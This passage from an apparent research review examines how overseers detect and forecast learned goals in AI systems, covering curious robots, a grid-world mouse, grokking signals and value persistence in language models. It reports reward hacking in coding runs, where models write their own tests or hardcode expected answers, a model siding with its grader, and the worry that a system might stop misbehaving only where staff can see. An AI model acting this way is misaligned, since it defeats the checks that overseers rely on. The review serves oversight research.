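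Yet the log records practice goals, which may be little help in predicting what the finished robot will do. The robot chose "ball, one unit right" because it predicted that trying it would help it learn. In this design, a separate policy can train on the stored results, and a user can later give that policy a goal. If training has worked, the finished robot moves the ball in whichever direction the user asks. An overseer still has to test this, because the policy might push the ball left whatever the user asks, even though the log contains thousands of attempts to push it right.

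The log also omits anything engineers didn't measure. If the robot bangs the joystick hard enough to damage it, an entry about the ball won't show the damage. The overseer might see a clear goal, a high score and steady progress, but miss the behaviour that most needs correction.

### Goals in a language the agent has learned

Engineers can't define every useful goal in advance, so some researchers let the agent learn its own way of describing goals. *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018) takes this approach, with a learner that also uses observations of another agent. A goal space learned this way can have dimensions that nobody has named.

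In such a space, the log might record the goal (0.7, −1.2, 0.3). The log is complete, but the overseer doesn't know what the numbers mean. One number might represent the ball's position, or a mixture of its position, the angle of the arm and the brightness of the room. To find out, the overseer could change one number at a time and watch what the robot tries to do, or train a probe to predict the ball's position from all three numbers. Either method could fail if the overseer didn't think to check for brightness.

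The meaning of the numbers may also change during training. Burda and colleagues note that learned features keep changing as the network that produces them learns. If that network also defines the robot's goals, (0.7, −1.2, 0.3) might refer to the left of the table on Monday and the right on Friday. To interpret the log, an overseer would need a copy of the network saved with each part of it. Designers could instead freeze the network once they understood it, but the robot could not then describe new kinds of goals.

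### Stages that a designer sets

Engineers can make a robot's development more predictable by choosing the stages themselves. Forestier and colleagues compared their robot's self-chosen order with other methods, including a hand-designed curriculum. For a robot like theirs, a designer might begin with hand movements, then add the joysticks, the smaller robot and finally the ball. The designer could also lock three of the arm's four joints and release them one at a time, much as in the theory of motor learning that Lungarella and colleagues described.

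These constraints would help an inspector. While the ball is unavailable, the robot can't practise with it, and before the next joint is released, the inspector can test everything the arm can do. But if a bright lamp always stood behind the joystick, the robot might learn to reach for the lamp instead, and it could carry that mistake into the next stage unless the inspector moved the lamp.

Oudeyer and colleagues argue that designed stages are hard to use for open-ended learning because designers have to write easier versions of every task and a reward for each, which might be feasible for one or two tasks but not for thousands. They add that designers may misjudge what is easy for a robot, since robots don't learn as people do. A curriculum the robot chooses for itself avoids both problems but gives the overseer no fixed schedule. Developers could combine the two approaches by letting the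 robot choose its goals within limits that people widen only after an inspection.

### Turning a person's purpose into a drive

Baldassarre and colleagues worry that a curious robot might become very good at things nobody needs, and that it might search someone's bag, break fragile objects or enter a forbidden room. Their Purpose framework separates a person's purpose from the robot's desire and its particular goals. It is meant to direct exploration without anyone having to specify every task.

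The framework divides desires into needs and missions. Designers build in needs, such as keeping the battery charged or learning about new objects, and the robot acquires missions from its users. A mission is aligned with the user's purpose if, in any given place, the same states of the world satisfy both. For example, the user might think of "fruit in a container" while the robot stores a pattern of camera readings, but the two are aligned as long as the same arrangements of fruit satisfy both. Designers can also rank desires, so that avoiding harm to people takes priority over cleaning the house.

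Baldassarre and colleagues imagine a robot that values human smiles and a charged battery. It discovers that a person smiles when it visits during the day but not at night, when she is asleep. The user then gives it the mission of visiting people during the day. The robot earns 1 point for each daytime visit and loses none for visiting at night. Later, the user adds a penalty of 10 points for night visits and a reward of up to 1 point for recharging at night. On one later night, the robot visits the sleeping person and recharges, so its mission score is −10 + 1 = −9.

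The user has noticed a gap in the robot's mission and closed it, which is the kind of correction that supporters of staged training hope for. But the robot's behaviour doesn't improve in the example, because Baldassarre and colleagues deliberately repeat its earlier actions to show how the new missions change the scores. The example therefore explains how a correction would affect the robot's motivations. It would take an experiment to find out whether a real robot would then stop visiting at night, and whether it would find some new way to collect its points.

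Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, build and test part of this framework. Their system uses language models for three tasks. The first model questions the user until the user confirms that the model has understood the purpose. The second divides the purpose into missions and gives each a weight. The third writes a drive for each mission, which is a formula that equals zero when the mission is complete and grows as the robot gets further from completing it.

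One mission is to put a red apple on the right side of a table. If x is the apple's position from left to right, with the middle at 0.5, the drive is max(0, 0.5 − x). An apple at 0.2 gives a drive of 0.3, and an apple anywhere in the right half gives 0. An overseer can check this formula before the robot moves and can easily see that it has no term for bruising the apple or knocking over a glass on the way.

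The researchers first tested whether the system could clarify vague requests. They wrote 15 for each of three tasks: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets and stacking cylinders by size. A computer compared each clarified request with an ideal description and scored their similarity in meaning from −1 to 1. The original requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and dialogue with the user made the scores consistently high. Adding a picture reduced the average number of rounds of dialogue from 4.5 to 3. However, the scores are only a rough guide to whether two descriptions express the same goal. Two descriptions that differ only in the words "left" and "right" might score highly even though they would send an apple to opposite sides of the table.

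An expert then examined the missions and drives by hand. The drives for sorting cylinders were very good, but those for stacking failed in 6 of 15 cases. The researchers traced the failures mainly to purposes that were still ambiguous after the dialogue. They also found that a clear purpose produced essentially the same drives on every run, while an ambiguous one often produced different drives, some of them invalid. They suggest using this variation as a signal to ask the user more questions. This check would be easy to run, but it could miss a misunderstanding that the system repeated every time.

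Finally, they gave a robot the purpose of putting a red cylinder in a box and pressing a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. In ten runs of 50 trials each, it consistently succeeded in three or four steps, close to the practical minimum. The drives clearly helped it learn the task, but the number of steps doesn't show which goal it learned. If the red cylinder was the only one available, a robot that had learned to put any cylinder in the box would have done equally well.

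### Catching and correcting an unwanted goal

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, start from the expectation that some mistakes will get through. They argue that full alignment is impossible, partly because people disagree about values and partly because values change. Developers should therefore ask when the remaining risk is acceptable. Their answer is that the possible harm must be limited, that people must be able to justify who bears the risk, and that they must be able to revise the judgement as they learn more.

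One proposal for bringing a robot into use has four stages. Developers first make the robot reliable and make sure its appearance doesn't mislead people about its abilities. For example, a humanoid robot whose joints bend further than a person's may move in ways that people nearby don't expect. Experts then decide where the robot can be used and what safeguards it needs, and can send it back for more work. Next, an organisation such as a hospital or museum introduces it gradually, phases out unwanted behaviour and sets limits on what it may learn. In the final stage, people can use it at home within those limits.

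These are stages of deployment, and a developer could apply them to a robot trained end to end. They include an explicit decision about whether to continue, go back or stop, which a training curriculum often lacks. They also allow for goals that emerge only after the robot meets real users. But van Lier and colleagues don't test their conceptual framework. "Phasing out" a behaviour could mean that the robot no longer has the goal behind it, or that it has only stopped pursuing that goal where the hospital's staff can see.

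None of the studies described here measured how often overseers detect an unwanted learned goal, or whether correcting it works. *From Language to Drives* came closest, because an expert checked the formulas and found faulty ones before a robot had learned from them. Burda and colleagues measured the effect of a distracting television, but they had put it there themselves and knew what to look for.

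Researchers could run the missing experiment on robots like these. They would train one group normally and give another a hidden flaw, such as a drive that rewards noise or a lamp that always stands behind the joystick. Inspectors who didn't know which robots were flawed would read the goal logs, test the robots' behaviour, or do both. The researchers would count the flaws the inspectors caught and their false alarms. They would then correct half of the flawed robots, continue training all of them, and test them again in new situations. To find out whether staging helps, they would repeat this with designed stages, self-chosen goals and one continuous run. The experiment might not need much computing power, since the learning system of the robot with the joysticks ran on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer.

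## Whether a goal seen early foretells the goal that comes later

An overseer who finds a system pursuing the wrong goal early in training still has to judge whether the system will keep that goal or soon drop it without correction. The most detailed evidence comes from a simulated mouse in a world small enough for researchers to calculate exactly how well the mouse was doing at each point in training.

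### The mouse that goes to the corner first

Elliott and colleagues trained their mouse on a 13-by-13 grid. Walls fill the outer ring, and the 121 cells inside are all open. At each step the mouse moves up, down, left or right. It earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the cheese on its first step, and every further step multiplies the reward by a factor γ. With γ at 0.98, for example, reaching the cheese in 11 steps earns 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82.

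A mixing parameter, α, controls how often the cheese is away from the top-left corner. In a share α of the training levels, the cheese is in a random cell. In the rest, it is in the corner. The mix stays the same throughout training, so the designers impose no stages. When α is 0.6 and γ is 0.98, the mouse usually goes through three stages anyway:

1. **Drifting.** It moves up half the time and left half the time, wherever the cheese is. It ends up in the corner, but wastes many steps bumping into walls.
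2. **Heading for the corner.** It takes a shortest path to the corner. If one of those paths passes through the cheese, it takes that one.
3. **Going to the cheese.** It takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever the cheese is.

Each stage lasts much longer than the change that ends it. An overseer who put the cheese below and to the right of the mouse during the second stage would correctly conclude that the mouse was seeking the corner.

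What happens next depends on α. If α is 0, the cheese is always in the corner during training, and the mouse never stops seeking the corner. If α is 0.6, the mouse later learns to go to the cheese. The same early finding can therefore precede opposite outcomes, and the overseer needs to know the mix of levels to tell which is more likely. The length of training matters too. In one run that Elliott and colleagues describe, stopping at checkpoint 2,000 would have produced a corner-seeking mouse.

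Some mice skipped the second stage. Elliott and colleagues tried 12 combinations of α and γ, with 14 or 15 mice for each. When γ was 0.99 and α was 0.6 or 0.7, the mice went directly from drifting to seeking the cheese. When γ was 0.98 and α was 0.7, only some did. Someone inspecting these mice shortly before the change would have seen them drifting up and left, with no sign that the cheese affected where they went.

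The settings also predict when the mouse will start heading for the corner. Elliott and colleagues fitted this formula to their runs:

training steps = −180 + 688α + 15.1 / (1 − γ)

For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the formula gives about 990 steps. Its errors were at most about 9%, although the researchers fitted it after the runs had finished. It uses no observations of the mouse, so it is a good example of the baseline that early inspection has to beat.

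### Measuring how complex a policy is

Elliott and colleagues explain the order of the stages by the complexity of each policy. They measure complexity with the local learning coefficient (λ). It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with models in which many different weight settings produce the same behaviour.

Regret is the shortfall in a policy's expected reward compared with the best possible policy. Some settings near the mouse's current weights increase its regret by no more than a small tolerance, ε. As ε gets smaller, the volume these settings fill shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. If λ is 1, halving ε halves the volume, and if λ is 2, it cuts the volume to a quarter. A higher λ therefore means that fewer nearby settings would do almost as well, so the weights must be set more precisely.

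Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a network of this size, so the researchers estimated it. They repeatedly disturbed the weights while keeping them close to their original values, measured the average increase in regret, and multiplied it by 1,000. They did this for 25 mice trained with α at 0.6 and γ at 0.98, the settings that most reliably produced all three stages.

| Stage | Average increase in regret | Mean λ | Standard deviation |
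|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | 0.028 | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Heading for the corner | 0.126 | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| Going to the cheese | 0.329 | 328.7 | 85.2 |

At each transition, regret fell sharply and λ rose sharply. The total size of the weights increased smoothly, so their growth alone does not explain the jumps in λ. In the second half of the last stage, λ slowly declined while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to the network settling into a simpler way of producing the same policy.

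### When a learner gives up a simple goal

The theory concerns an idealised Bayesian learner. Unlike the real mouse, which has one set of weights at a time, this learner considers every possible setting and gives each a probability, which it updates as it gains experience. Elliott and colleagues proved that after n episodes, the learner favours the policy with the lowest value of

nG + λ log n

where G is the policy's regret and log is the natural logarithm. The formula penalises both regret and complexity. The regret penalty grows in proportion to n, but the complexity penalty grows much more slowly. A simple policy with high regret can therefore win at first and lose later.

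To find when the learner switches from the corner to the cheese, set the two totals equal:

nG(corner) + λ(corner) log n = nG(cheese) + λ(cheese) log n

Rearranging gives the switching condition:

n / log n = [λ(cheese) − λ(corner)] / [G(corner) − G(cheese)]

The numerator of the fraction on the right is the difference in complexity, 328.7 − 126.2 = 202.5 for these mice. If seeking the corner leads to 0.2 more regret than seeking the cheese, the fraction is about 1,012 and the learner switches after about 9,250 episodes. If the regret gap is a tenth as large, 0.02, the fraction is about 10,125 and the learner keeps the wrong goal for about 118,000 episodes, almost 13 times as long.

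If the cheese is always in the corner, the regret gap is zero and the learner never switches, which matches the mice that never stopped seeking the corner.

The same arithmetic may explain why some mice skip the second stage. Moving from drifting to heading for the corner adds 97.8 to λ, about half as much as the next step adds. The idealised learner will adopt this middle policy only if doing so reduces regret by at least about half as much as the next step does. When γ is close to 1, drifting loses little reward, because ten wasted steps reduce the reward by about 10% at γ = 0.99, compared with 26% at γ = 0.97. Heading for the corner then reduces regret too little to justify the extra complexity. This is only a rough explanation, since the values of λ come from a single combination of α and γ, but it fits the settings in which the real mice skipped the stage.

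The episode counts are illustrations, not forecasts for the real mouse. Elliott and colleagues say that how gradient descent relates to the idealised learner is still an open question. The formula also leaves out smaller terms, including the learner's starting assumptions, which could delay or prevent a switch. For a policy that isn't the best available, such as seeking the corner, the formula depends on a technical condition that has to be checked separately. The estimates of λ also vary a lot between runs. The experiments do support the theory's qualitative prediction that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

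If real training works at all like the idealised learner's, the wrong goals that last longest are also the least likely to show up in the training score. Some curricula automatically search for levels where a wrong goal does lower the reward.

Elliott and colleagues think the same trade-off may operate in larger systems. A model trained to score answers as people would may learn to favor longer ones, because that rule is simpler than judging quality and nearly as accurate on the training examples. An agent trained on many tasks might learn to acquire resources in all of them, since that could be simpler than learning the best policy for each. These are analogies, and the experiments cover only the grid.

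### Refinement or replacement

Elliott and colleagues contrast two views of training. In the first, which they describe as prevailing though mostly unstated, later policies refine and extend earlier ones, and a system that hasn't reached the best policy needs more computing power or a better training method. In the second, a later policy can work in a fundamentally different way from the one before it, and a system may remain at a worse policy because that policy is simple enough to be the better choice for the amount of experience so far.

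How trainers should respond to an early goal depends on whether later training refines goals or replaces them. If it refines them, trainers should correct a corner-seeking mouse promptly. If it replaces them, trainers might spend effort correcting a goal that would have disappeared anyway, or approve a good goal that doesn't survive the next transition.

Good goals are somewhat protected from replacement, because the typical transition reduces regret. A mouse that already takes the shortest path to the cheese has no higher-reward policy to switch to. But if the reward has a loophole, a complicated way of cheating may get more reward than honest work. The switching condition then applies to the honest policy as it did to the corner policy, and the learner drops honesty once it has enough experience. The agent in Geodesic Research's toy model gave up its honest approach for much the same reason.

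The mouse's behaviour could also be described as the gradual addition of skills, so it isn't clear evidence for replacement. At first the mouse moves only up and left, at random. In the second stage it still moves only up and left, but it chooses between the two directions and already goes through the cheese when the cheese is on its way. A few runs include another stage, in which the mouse reaches the cheese by a shortest path from most positions but never moves right, so it fails when the cheese is to its right. In the last stage it also moves right.

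The jump in λ shows that the policy became more complex, but not whether the network discarded whatever had been sending the mouse to the corner or built on top of it. One test would be to remove the cheese from a fully trained mouse's grid. If the mouse then went to the corner, the old tendency would have survived alongside the new one.

For language models, some evidence supports refinement. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examined how reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. The strongest direction of change accounted for more than 99% of the improvement in reasoning, and the change along it was nearly linear throughout training. The researchers could therefore extrapolate the final weights from a short early period, which sped up training by up to 2.5 times while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance. In a later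 version of the study, Yuchen and colleagues report the result for 13 models and 10 training algorithms.

However, this evidence is about reasoning scores, and a model could improve steadily at mathematics whatever its goal. The growing tendency of OpenAI's o3 to side with its grader is more like a goal. It also looks like refinement, since a weak early tendency became strong, but there were only four checkpoints from one run, and a sudden change could have happened between them.

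### When an early rate is a poor forecast

Reward hacking offers a larger test of whether early behaviour predicts later behaviour. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs in which small language models learned to solve programming problems. Each run left one of two loopholes open. In one, the model could write its own test function, which the grader would then run. In the other, it could see some example tests and write a program that returned the expected answers. *SimHack* defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploited the loophole.

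The models that hacked most at the start didn't always reach this onset first. Some models with a higher initial rate took substantially longer, while others hacked very little at first, then discovered the loophole and exploited it more and more. Models that started out identical also reached the onset at very different times when the researchers changed the order of the problems, the number of attempts at each or the learning rate. Repeated runs with the same settings varied too.

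A fault that was rare early on could still become the dominant one later. In the version with visible tests, many early programs passed those tests but were wrong in ordinary ways. Programs that just returned the expected answers were much rarer, yet they came to dominate. An overseer who ranked the early faults by frequency would have ranked this one too low.

Deng and colleagues got better forecasts by modelling how training changes behaviour. For each programming problem, their simulator assigns probabilities that the model will solve it correctly, hack it or do something else. It samples a batch of attempts and then updates the probabilities, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacks on others more likely. They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict when a model with 4 billion parameters would start hacking under eight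 sets of training conditions not used to fit it.

| Source of the forecast | Error in the median onset | Correlation with the true ranking of training conditions |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs under the same conditions | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The simulator starts from the model's early behaviour, so early readings help the forecast when combined with the training conditions and experience of how similar runs developed. But the researchers had left the loopholes in themselves and could detect when a model used them. They were also forecasting a behaviour, which may not reflect a stable goal. A model that writes its own tests on programming problems might not look for loopholes anywhere else.

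Chance limits how well an early goal can predict a later one, and overseers can measure that limit with a forked run. They copy one checkpoint several times and continue training each copy with different random choices, such as the order of the data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such experiments on ordinary networks. Copies made early in training could reach quite different solutions, while copies made later tended to reach closely related ones.

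The same method could show when a goal becomes settled. If half the copies of a drifting mouse ended up seeking the cheese and half the corner, the overseer could not have learned from inspecting the original where a particular copy would go. If all of them ended up seeking the cheese, that outcome would have been settled, under those training conditions, by the checkpoint at which they were copied, and the overseer could look for an early sign of it.

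### Hidden progress and grokking

If training replaces goals suddenly, overseers would like a warning, and earlier research on grokking gave them some reason to hope for one. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. The standard example is clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. The network soon gets every training example right, but for a long time its answers to new sums are little better than guesses. Then its accuracy on new sums rises sharply.

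Researchers who examined the inner workings of such networks found that the general method had been forming gradually while learning seemed to have stalled. The network was still relying on memorised answers, which hid this progress. Accuracy jumped once the general method was complete, and training then removed the parts that did the memorising. One behaviour can therefore suddenly replace another at the end of a gradual change inside the network.

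This finding led researchers to develop progress measures, numbers that are calculated from a network's internals and change steadily while a mechanism forms. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive these measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. An overseer watching a live run doesn't have the finished mechanism. Barez and colleagues make the same criticism of λ, which researchers have mostly matched to known transitions after training and have not yet used to predict one. They also caution that the numerical results from grokking may not carry over to large language models, which train on far more data and usually see much of it only a few times.

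More recently, Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, looks for general warning signs by measuring how much the result of two training updates depends on their order. Xu updates the weights on batch A and then batch B, then starts again from the same weights and updates on B and then A. The commutator defect is the distance between the two results, divided by the product of the sizes of the two updates. It is zero if the order makes no difference.

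Xu tested this on two tasks, translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. The defect rose before the network learned the general rule in 11 of the 12 command runs that eventually grokked, and in all 15 of the bracket runs. For the command task, the warning time followed the formula

warning time = 0.149 × T^1.18

where T is the step at which the network generalises. A network that generalises at step 10,000 would give about 7,800 steps' warning. Changes to training that increased the defect also made grokking happen sooner, by about 32% on commands and 50% on brackets, so it seems to be more than a by-product.

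With a warning this early, it is hard to predict when the change will happen. The overseer would need a formula like Xu's, fitted to earlier runs on the same task. The networks were also tiny, with at most about 1.5 million parameters. An alarm is useful only if it doesn't go off when no change is coming. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports the trade-off between false alarms and warning time for its own signal, which rises around the transition in clock arithmetic.

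### Forecasts made in advance

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, applied a stricter test by fixing the forecasting rules before running the experiments to check them. Howe forecast when language models would acquire induction, the pattern-continuing ability that comes from induction heads, using the simpler previous-token mechanism that forms before those heads as the warning sign.

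In 30 small models with identical settings, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before induction, about 15% of the training up to that point, and it ranked the models almost perfectly by when induction would appear. A rule based on the training loss ranked them equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, so it was detecting a change already under way. The models also got slightly better at copying before induction appeared, but this early improvement in behaviour was unrelated to when induction appeared.

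Howe then used the alarm to predict that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps later. Without adjustment, this rule was right for all ten models with a wider network and for nine of ten trained on a different artificial language. It also raised no false alarms in the comparison models that could not learn induction.

Two further tests exposed weaknesses. Howe built a language in which keeping track of the previous token was useful in itself, and trained ten models that couldn't develop induction, but the alarm went off in all ten. Requiring an early change in behaviour at the same time removed these false alarms. Howe also found that halving the learning rate more than doubled the interval between the alarm and the appearance of induction, so the original rule would have failed. A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, the alarm came about 84% of the way to induction,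 so multiplying the alarm time by 1.19 forecasts when induction will appear. This rule was right for all five models in a new test.

The approach depends on knowing what to look for. In separate experiments on grokking, Howe tried a signal that required no knowledge of the mechanism. It seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning of the transition, but it produced false alarms in a follow-up test. It had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training, not the approaching transition.

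Howe notes that most of the capabilities people worry about have no known precursor. Developers of the largest models also train each model only once, so they have neither the groups of similar runs that made these forecasts possible nor comparison runs in which the capability can't develop.

Goals are harder still to predict, because induction is an ability with a clear test and a well-understood mechanism. For the mouse, the nearest equivalent would be an early sign that it was about to start seeking the cheese. One candidate is its habit of passing through the cheese on the way to the corner, which shows that the network already uses the cheese's location. An overseer who tested only whether the mouse chose the cheese over the corner would miss this habit. But the mice that skip the second stage never show it, so its absence wouldn't be reassuring.

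Barez and colleagues describe one study that comes closer to forecasting a change in goals. It used signs such as falling variety in a model's outputs, and growing uncertainty in the model that scores them, to predict reward hacking at later checkpoints. Given one case that would lead to hacking and one that wouldn't, the method would rate the first as riskier about 82% of the time. That is well above chance, but overseers who relied on the method alone would still make many mistakes.

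A warning also may not show whether the coming change is good or bad. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) trained an image network normally for two epochs (passes through the data) and then altered its training in several ways. In the slower cases, an internal signal departed from its normal course about eight epochs before the network's accuracy did. In one of those cases, accuracy then improved. The researchers ran each alteration only once and chose their alarm thresholds afterwards, so the eight-epoch lead may not replicate.

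Even a measure that gives no advance notice can help an overseer whose tests are too narrow. Elliott and colleagues also estimated λ using only levels with the cheese in the corner, where a mouse pursuing either goal gets the same score. λ still often spiked or changed course when the mouse's goal switched from the corner to the cheese, although these estimates were much noisier than those from the full mix of levels. An overseer who saw such a spike would have a reason to test the mouse's goal again with the cheese in new places.

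## Whether drives and values learned early persist

Any forecast of a system's later goal depends on how much of its early learning survives further training. The mouse could keep an ability, such as finding its way through a maze, or a habit or value, such as heading for the corner. (In a language model, the habit or value might be a tendency to take one side in an argument.) The mouse could also keep a drive after the reward for it has gone. If its trainers once rewarded it for surprise, it might still seek out new things after that reward ends. One of these can persist without the others; for example, a mouse might keep every skill it learned while exploring but lose the drive to explore.

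### Early damage that later training doesn't repair

The oldest evidence concerns abilities. If a kitten can't see through one eye during a critical period early in life, it may never see well through that eye, even after the cause is gone. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017), Achille, Rovere and Soatto looked for the same effect in artificial networks. They trained networks to classify small photographs, starting with versions blurred by shrinking them from 32 pixels across to 8 and enlarging them again. After a chosen number of epochs, they switched to sharp images and trained for another 160 epochs. Every network therefore got as much practice on sharp images as a network trained only on sharp images.

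If the switch came later than the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up with up to three times the normal error, and more training didn't help. In a second experiment, the blur lasted only 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most harm about 30 epochs into training, when a network normally learns fastest, and little or none later.

Networks that began with other faults in their training data, either upside-down images or scrambled labels, soon recovered once the researchers corrected the fault. Even images of pure noise did less harm than blurred ones, because a network learns nothing about photographs from noise but wrongly learns from blur that they contain no fine detail.

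To explain the critical period, Achille and colleagues measured how strongly a network's output depends on its weights, using the trace of a quantity called the Fisher information:

tr(F) = E‖∇ log p(y|x)‖²

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the network gives answer y to image x, and ∇ measures how fast the logarithm of that probability changes with the weights. The formula squares the size of that change and averages it over images and answers. This average rose steeply early in training, then fell while accuracy kept improving, and it closely tracked the network's sensitivity to blur. A normal network came to rely mostly on its middle layers, but one trained on blurred images relied on its top layer. The network trained on blurred images reorganised itself if sharp images arrived early enough, but kept its existing arrangement if they arrived late.

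A wrong goal seems more like scrambled labels than like blur, because the system gets clear input but responds to it wrongly. This similarity is only limited evidence that early goals are easy to correct. In the label experiment, later training contradicted the wrong labels on ordinary images, whereas it contradicts a proxy goal only in situations where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior.

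Later work has found critical periods in much simpler networks. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) analyses them mathematically and links them to the network's depth and the structure of its data. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) proposes a way to find the epoch at which they occur.

Early training can also impair a reinforcement learner's later learning. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, updated its network 100,000 times on those alone, and then resumed normal training. Almost a million steps later, it still hadn't recovered. Another agent, trained less extremely with nine updates per step, also performed badly. But a fresh network trained on that agent's recorded experience quickly approached the best possible performance, which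 shows that the agent had collected the data it needed but couldn't learn from it.

To fix this, they periodically reset the last few layers of the network, or sometimes all of it, while keeping the stored experience. This raised a typical score from 0.38 to 0.48 on a set of Atari games, and from 501 to 656 on simulated robot tasks. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that researchers have since moved from overfitting to more measurable explanations, such as units that stop responding and weights that grow too large. A reset might also remove an early bad habit, but the network could relearn it from the stored experience if the reward still allowed it.

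### What remains of curiosity when its reward stops

The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (*URLB*) comes close to testing for leftover drives. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm for 2 million steps on intrinsic rewards alone. They then replaced the intrinsic reward with a task reward and trained the robots for 100,000 more steps on tasks such as standing, jumping or reaching for a target. They compared eight kinds of intrinsic reward.

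The best methods reached 40% to 70% of the score of a conventional agent trained on the task for 2 million steps. When the robots received exact positions instead of camera images, starting with a random network was often about as good as starting with a pretrained one. In 9 of 18 comparisons, longer pretraining either didn't help the robots learn their tasks or made them learn less well.

Leftover curiosity could explain this, because a robot that still sought novelty would waste steps looking for it. But the robots might also have lost some of their capacity to learn, or have started the task with unhelpful movements. Laskin and colleagues measured only the task reward, which isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

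The robots were also unlikely to stay curious. They chose each action from what they currently observed and kept no record of where they had been, so they had little means of telling new things from familiar ones. They could more easily have kept a habit of movements that used to earn the reward.

Later experiments offer hints about whether a drive to explore persists. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, describes agents that received a bonus for exploring a small world of four rooms. With the largest bonus, the agent practically ignored the task reward until the bonus had faded. It did eventually turn to the task, which is weak evidence against a lasting drive. *Exploration by Running Away from the Past* (2024) used a bonus that shrank to zero halfway through training. The second half would be a good time to look for leftover exploration, but the experiment tested how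 well the bonus helped agents learn their tasks.

Language-model agents with a memory may be better subjects, because they can compare what they see with what they have seen before. In *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026), researchers halved, doubled or replaced such an agent's curiosity reward on a simulated paint-mixing task. These changes affected the speed and stability of learning, but all the curious agents reached a similar level of performance. Without any curiosity reward, the agent stopped improving sooner. These results also concern ability.

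A direct test would compare two agents that are equally good at a task, only one of which was once rewarded for curiosity. Researchers would freeze both networks so that neither could learn during the test, then let each agent choose between a direct route to its reward and a slightly longer one past a new object. If the agent once rewarded for curiosity took the longer route more often than the other, for many kinds of new object, its drive would have survived. If it did so only for objects like those in its training, it would probably have kept a habit. Repeating the test after more training on the task would show how long the drive or habit lasts.

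### When a language model's values take shape

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the values that Llama and Qwen models expressed through two phases of post-training. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In the second, preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better.

At checkpoints in both phases, the researchers asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. Another model classified each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral. The researchers then calculated how far the probability of each stance moved during a phase, and what fraction of the phase passed before that probability came close to its highest or lowest point.

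The values that models expressed changed early in training, in the direction of the opinions in the data. When a small Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9% of the training. When the same model trained instead on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, it hardly became more neutral, but its probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15. About 72% of the sampled WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the sampled Alpaca examples were supportive. The makers of both datasets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions, so the effect on opinions was unintended.

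Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation then changes values very little. But their figures include some sizeable shifts. On climate change, support rose by 0.20 with one method and by 0.27 with another. They suggest that standard preference data usually have little effect on values because the better and worse answers differ mostly in style.

To test this, the researchers built 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides. Training with a method called DPO raised the model's support for immigration by 0.53 when the pairs favoured support, which the model already leaned towards. When the pairs favoured opposition, the model moved only part of the way towards it. Training with another method, PPO, changed its support by 0.00 and −0.02 in the same two cases.

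Part of this persistence comes from the training method. PPO maximises

reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

so it penalises the model for moving away from what supervised fine-tuning produced. When the researchers reduced β, values moved more. A value that survives preference optimisation may therefore survive because designers have tied the model to its starting point, and it could fade once they loosen the tie. Bhatia and colleagues also measured what models write about contested topics, which is closer to a habit than to a goal that guides action.

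### The pull back towards pretraining

Further fine-tuning can also undo what a model learned in post-training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that such a model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, and they compare it to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the pair, the softer spring stretches further. In the model, the amount of data plays the part of stiffness:

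|D₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| × Δ₂

A small amount of new training moves a model away from both its pretraining data and its alignment data. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the new training disturbs the alignment about 1,000 times as much as it disturbs the pretraining.

The derivation treats the model as if it had learned from all the data together, so it doesn't account for the order of training. Pretraining has the most influence because it uses so much data, whether or not it came first. On this account, the effects of a brief early stage of training would be as fragile as those of a brief late one. The derivation also assumes a particular statistical pattern in the data, an assumption Ji and colleagues list as its main theoretical limitation.

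In one experiment, models were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on up to 2,000 examples of unsafe ones. The models with more safety training started out safer, but their safety declined faster at first and then more slowly. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Tests with positive and negative film reviews gave similar results.

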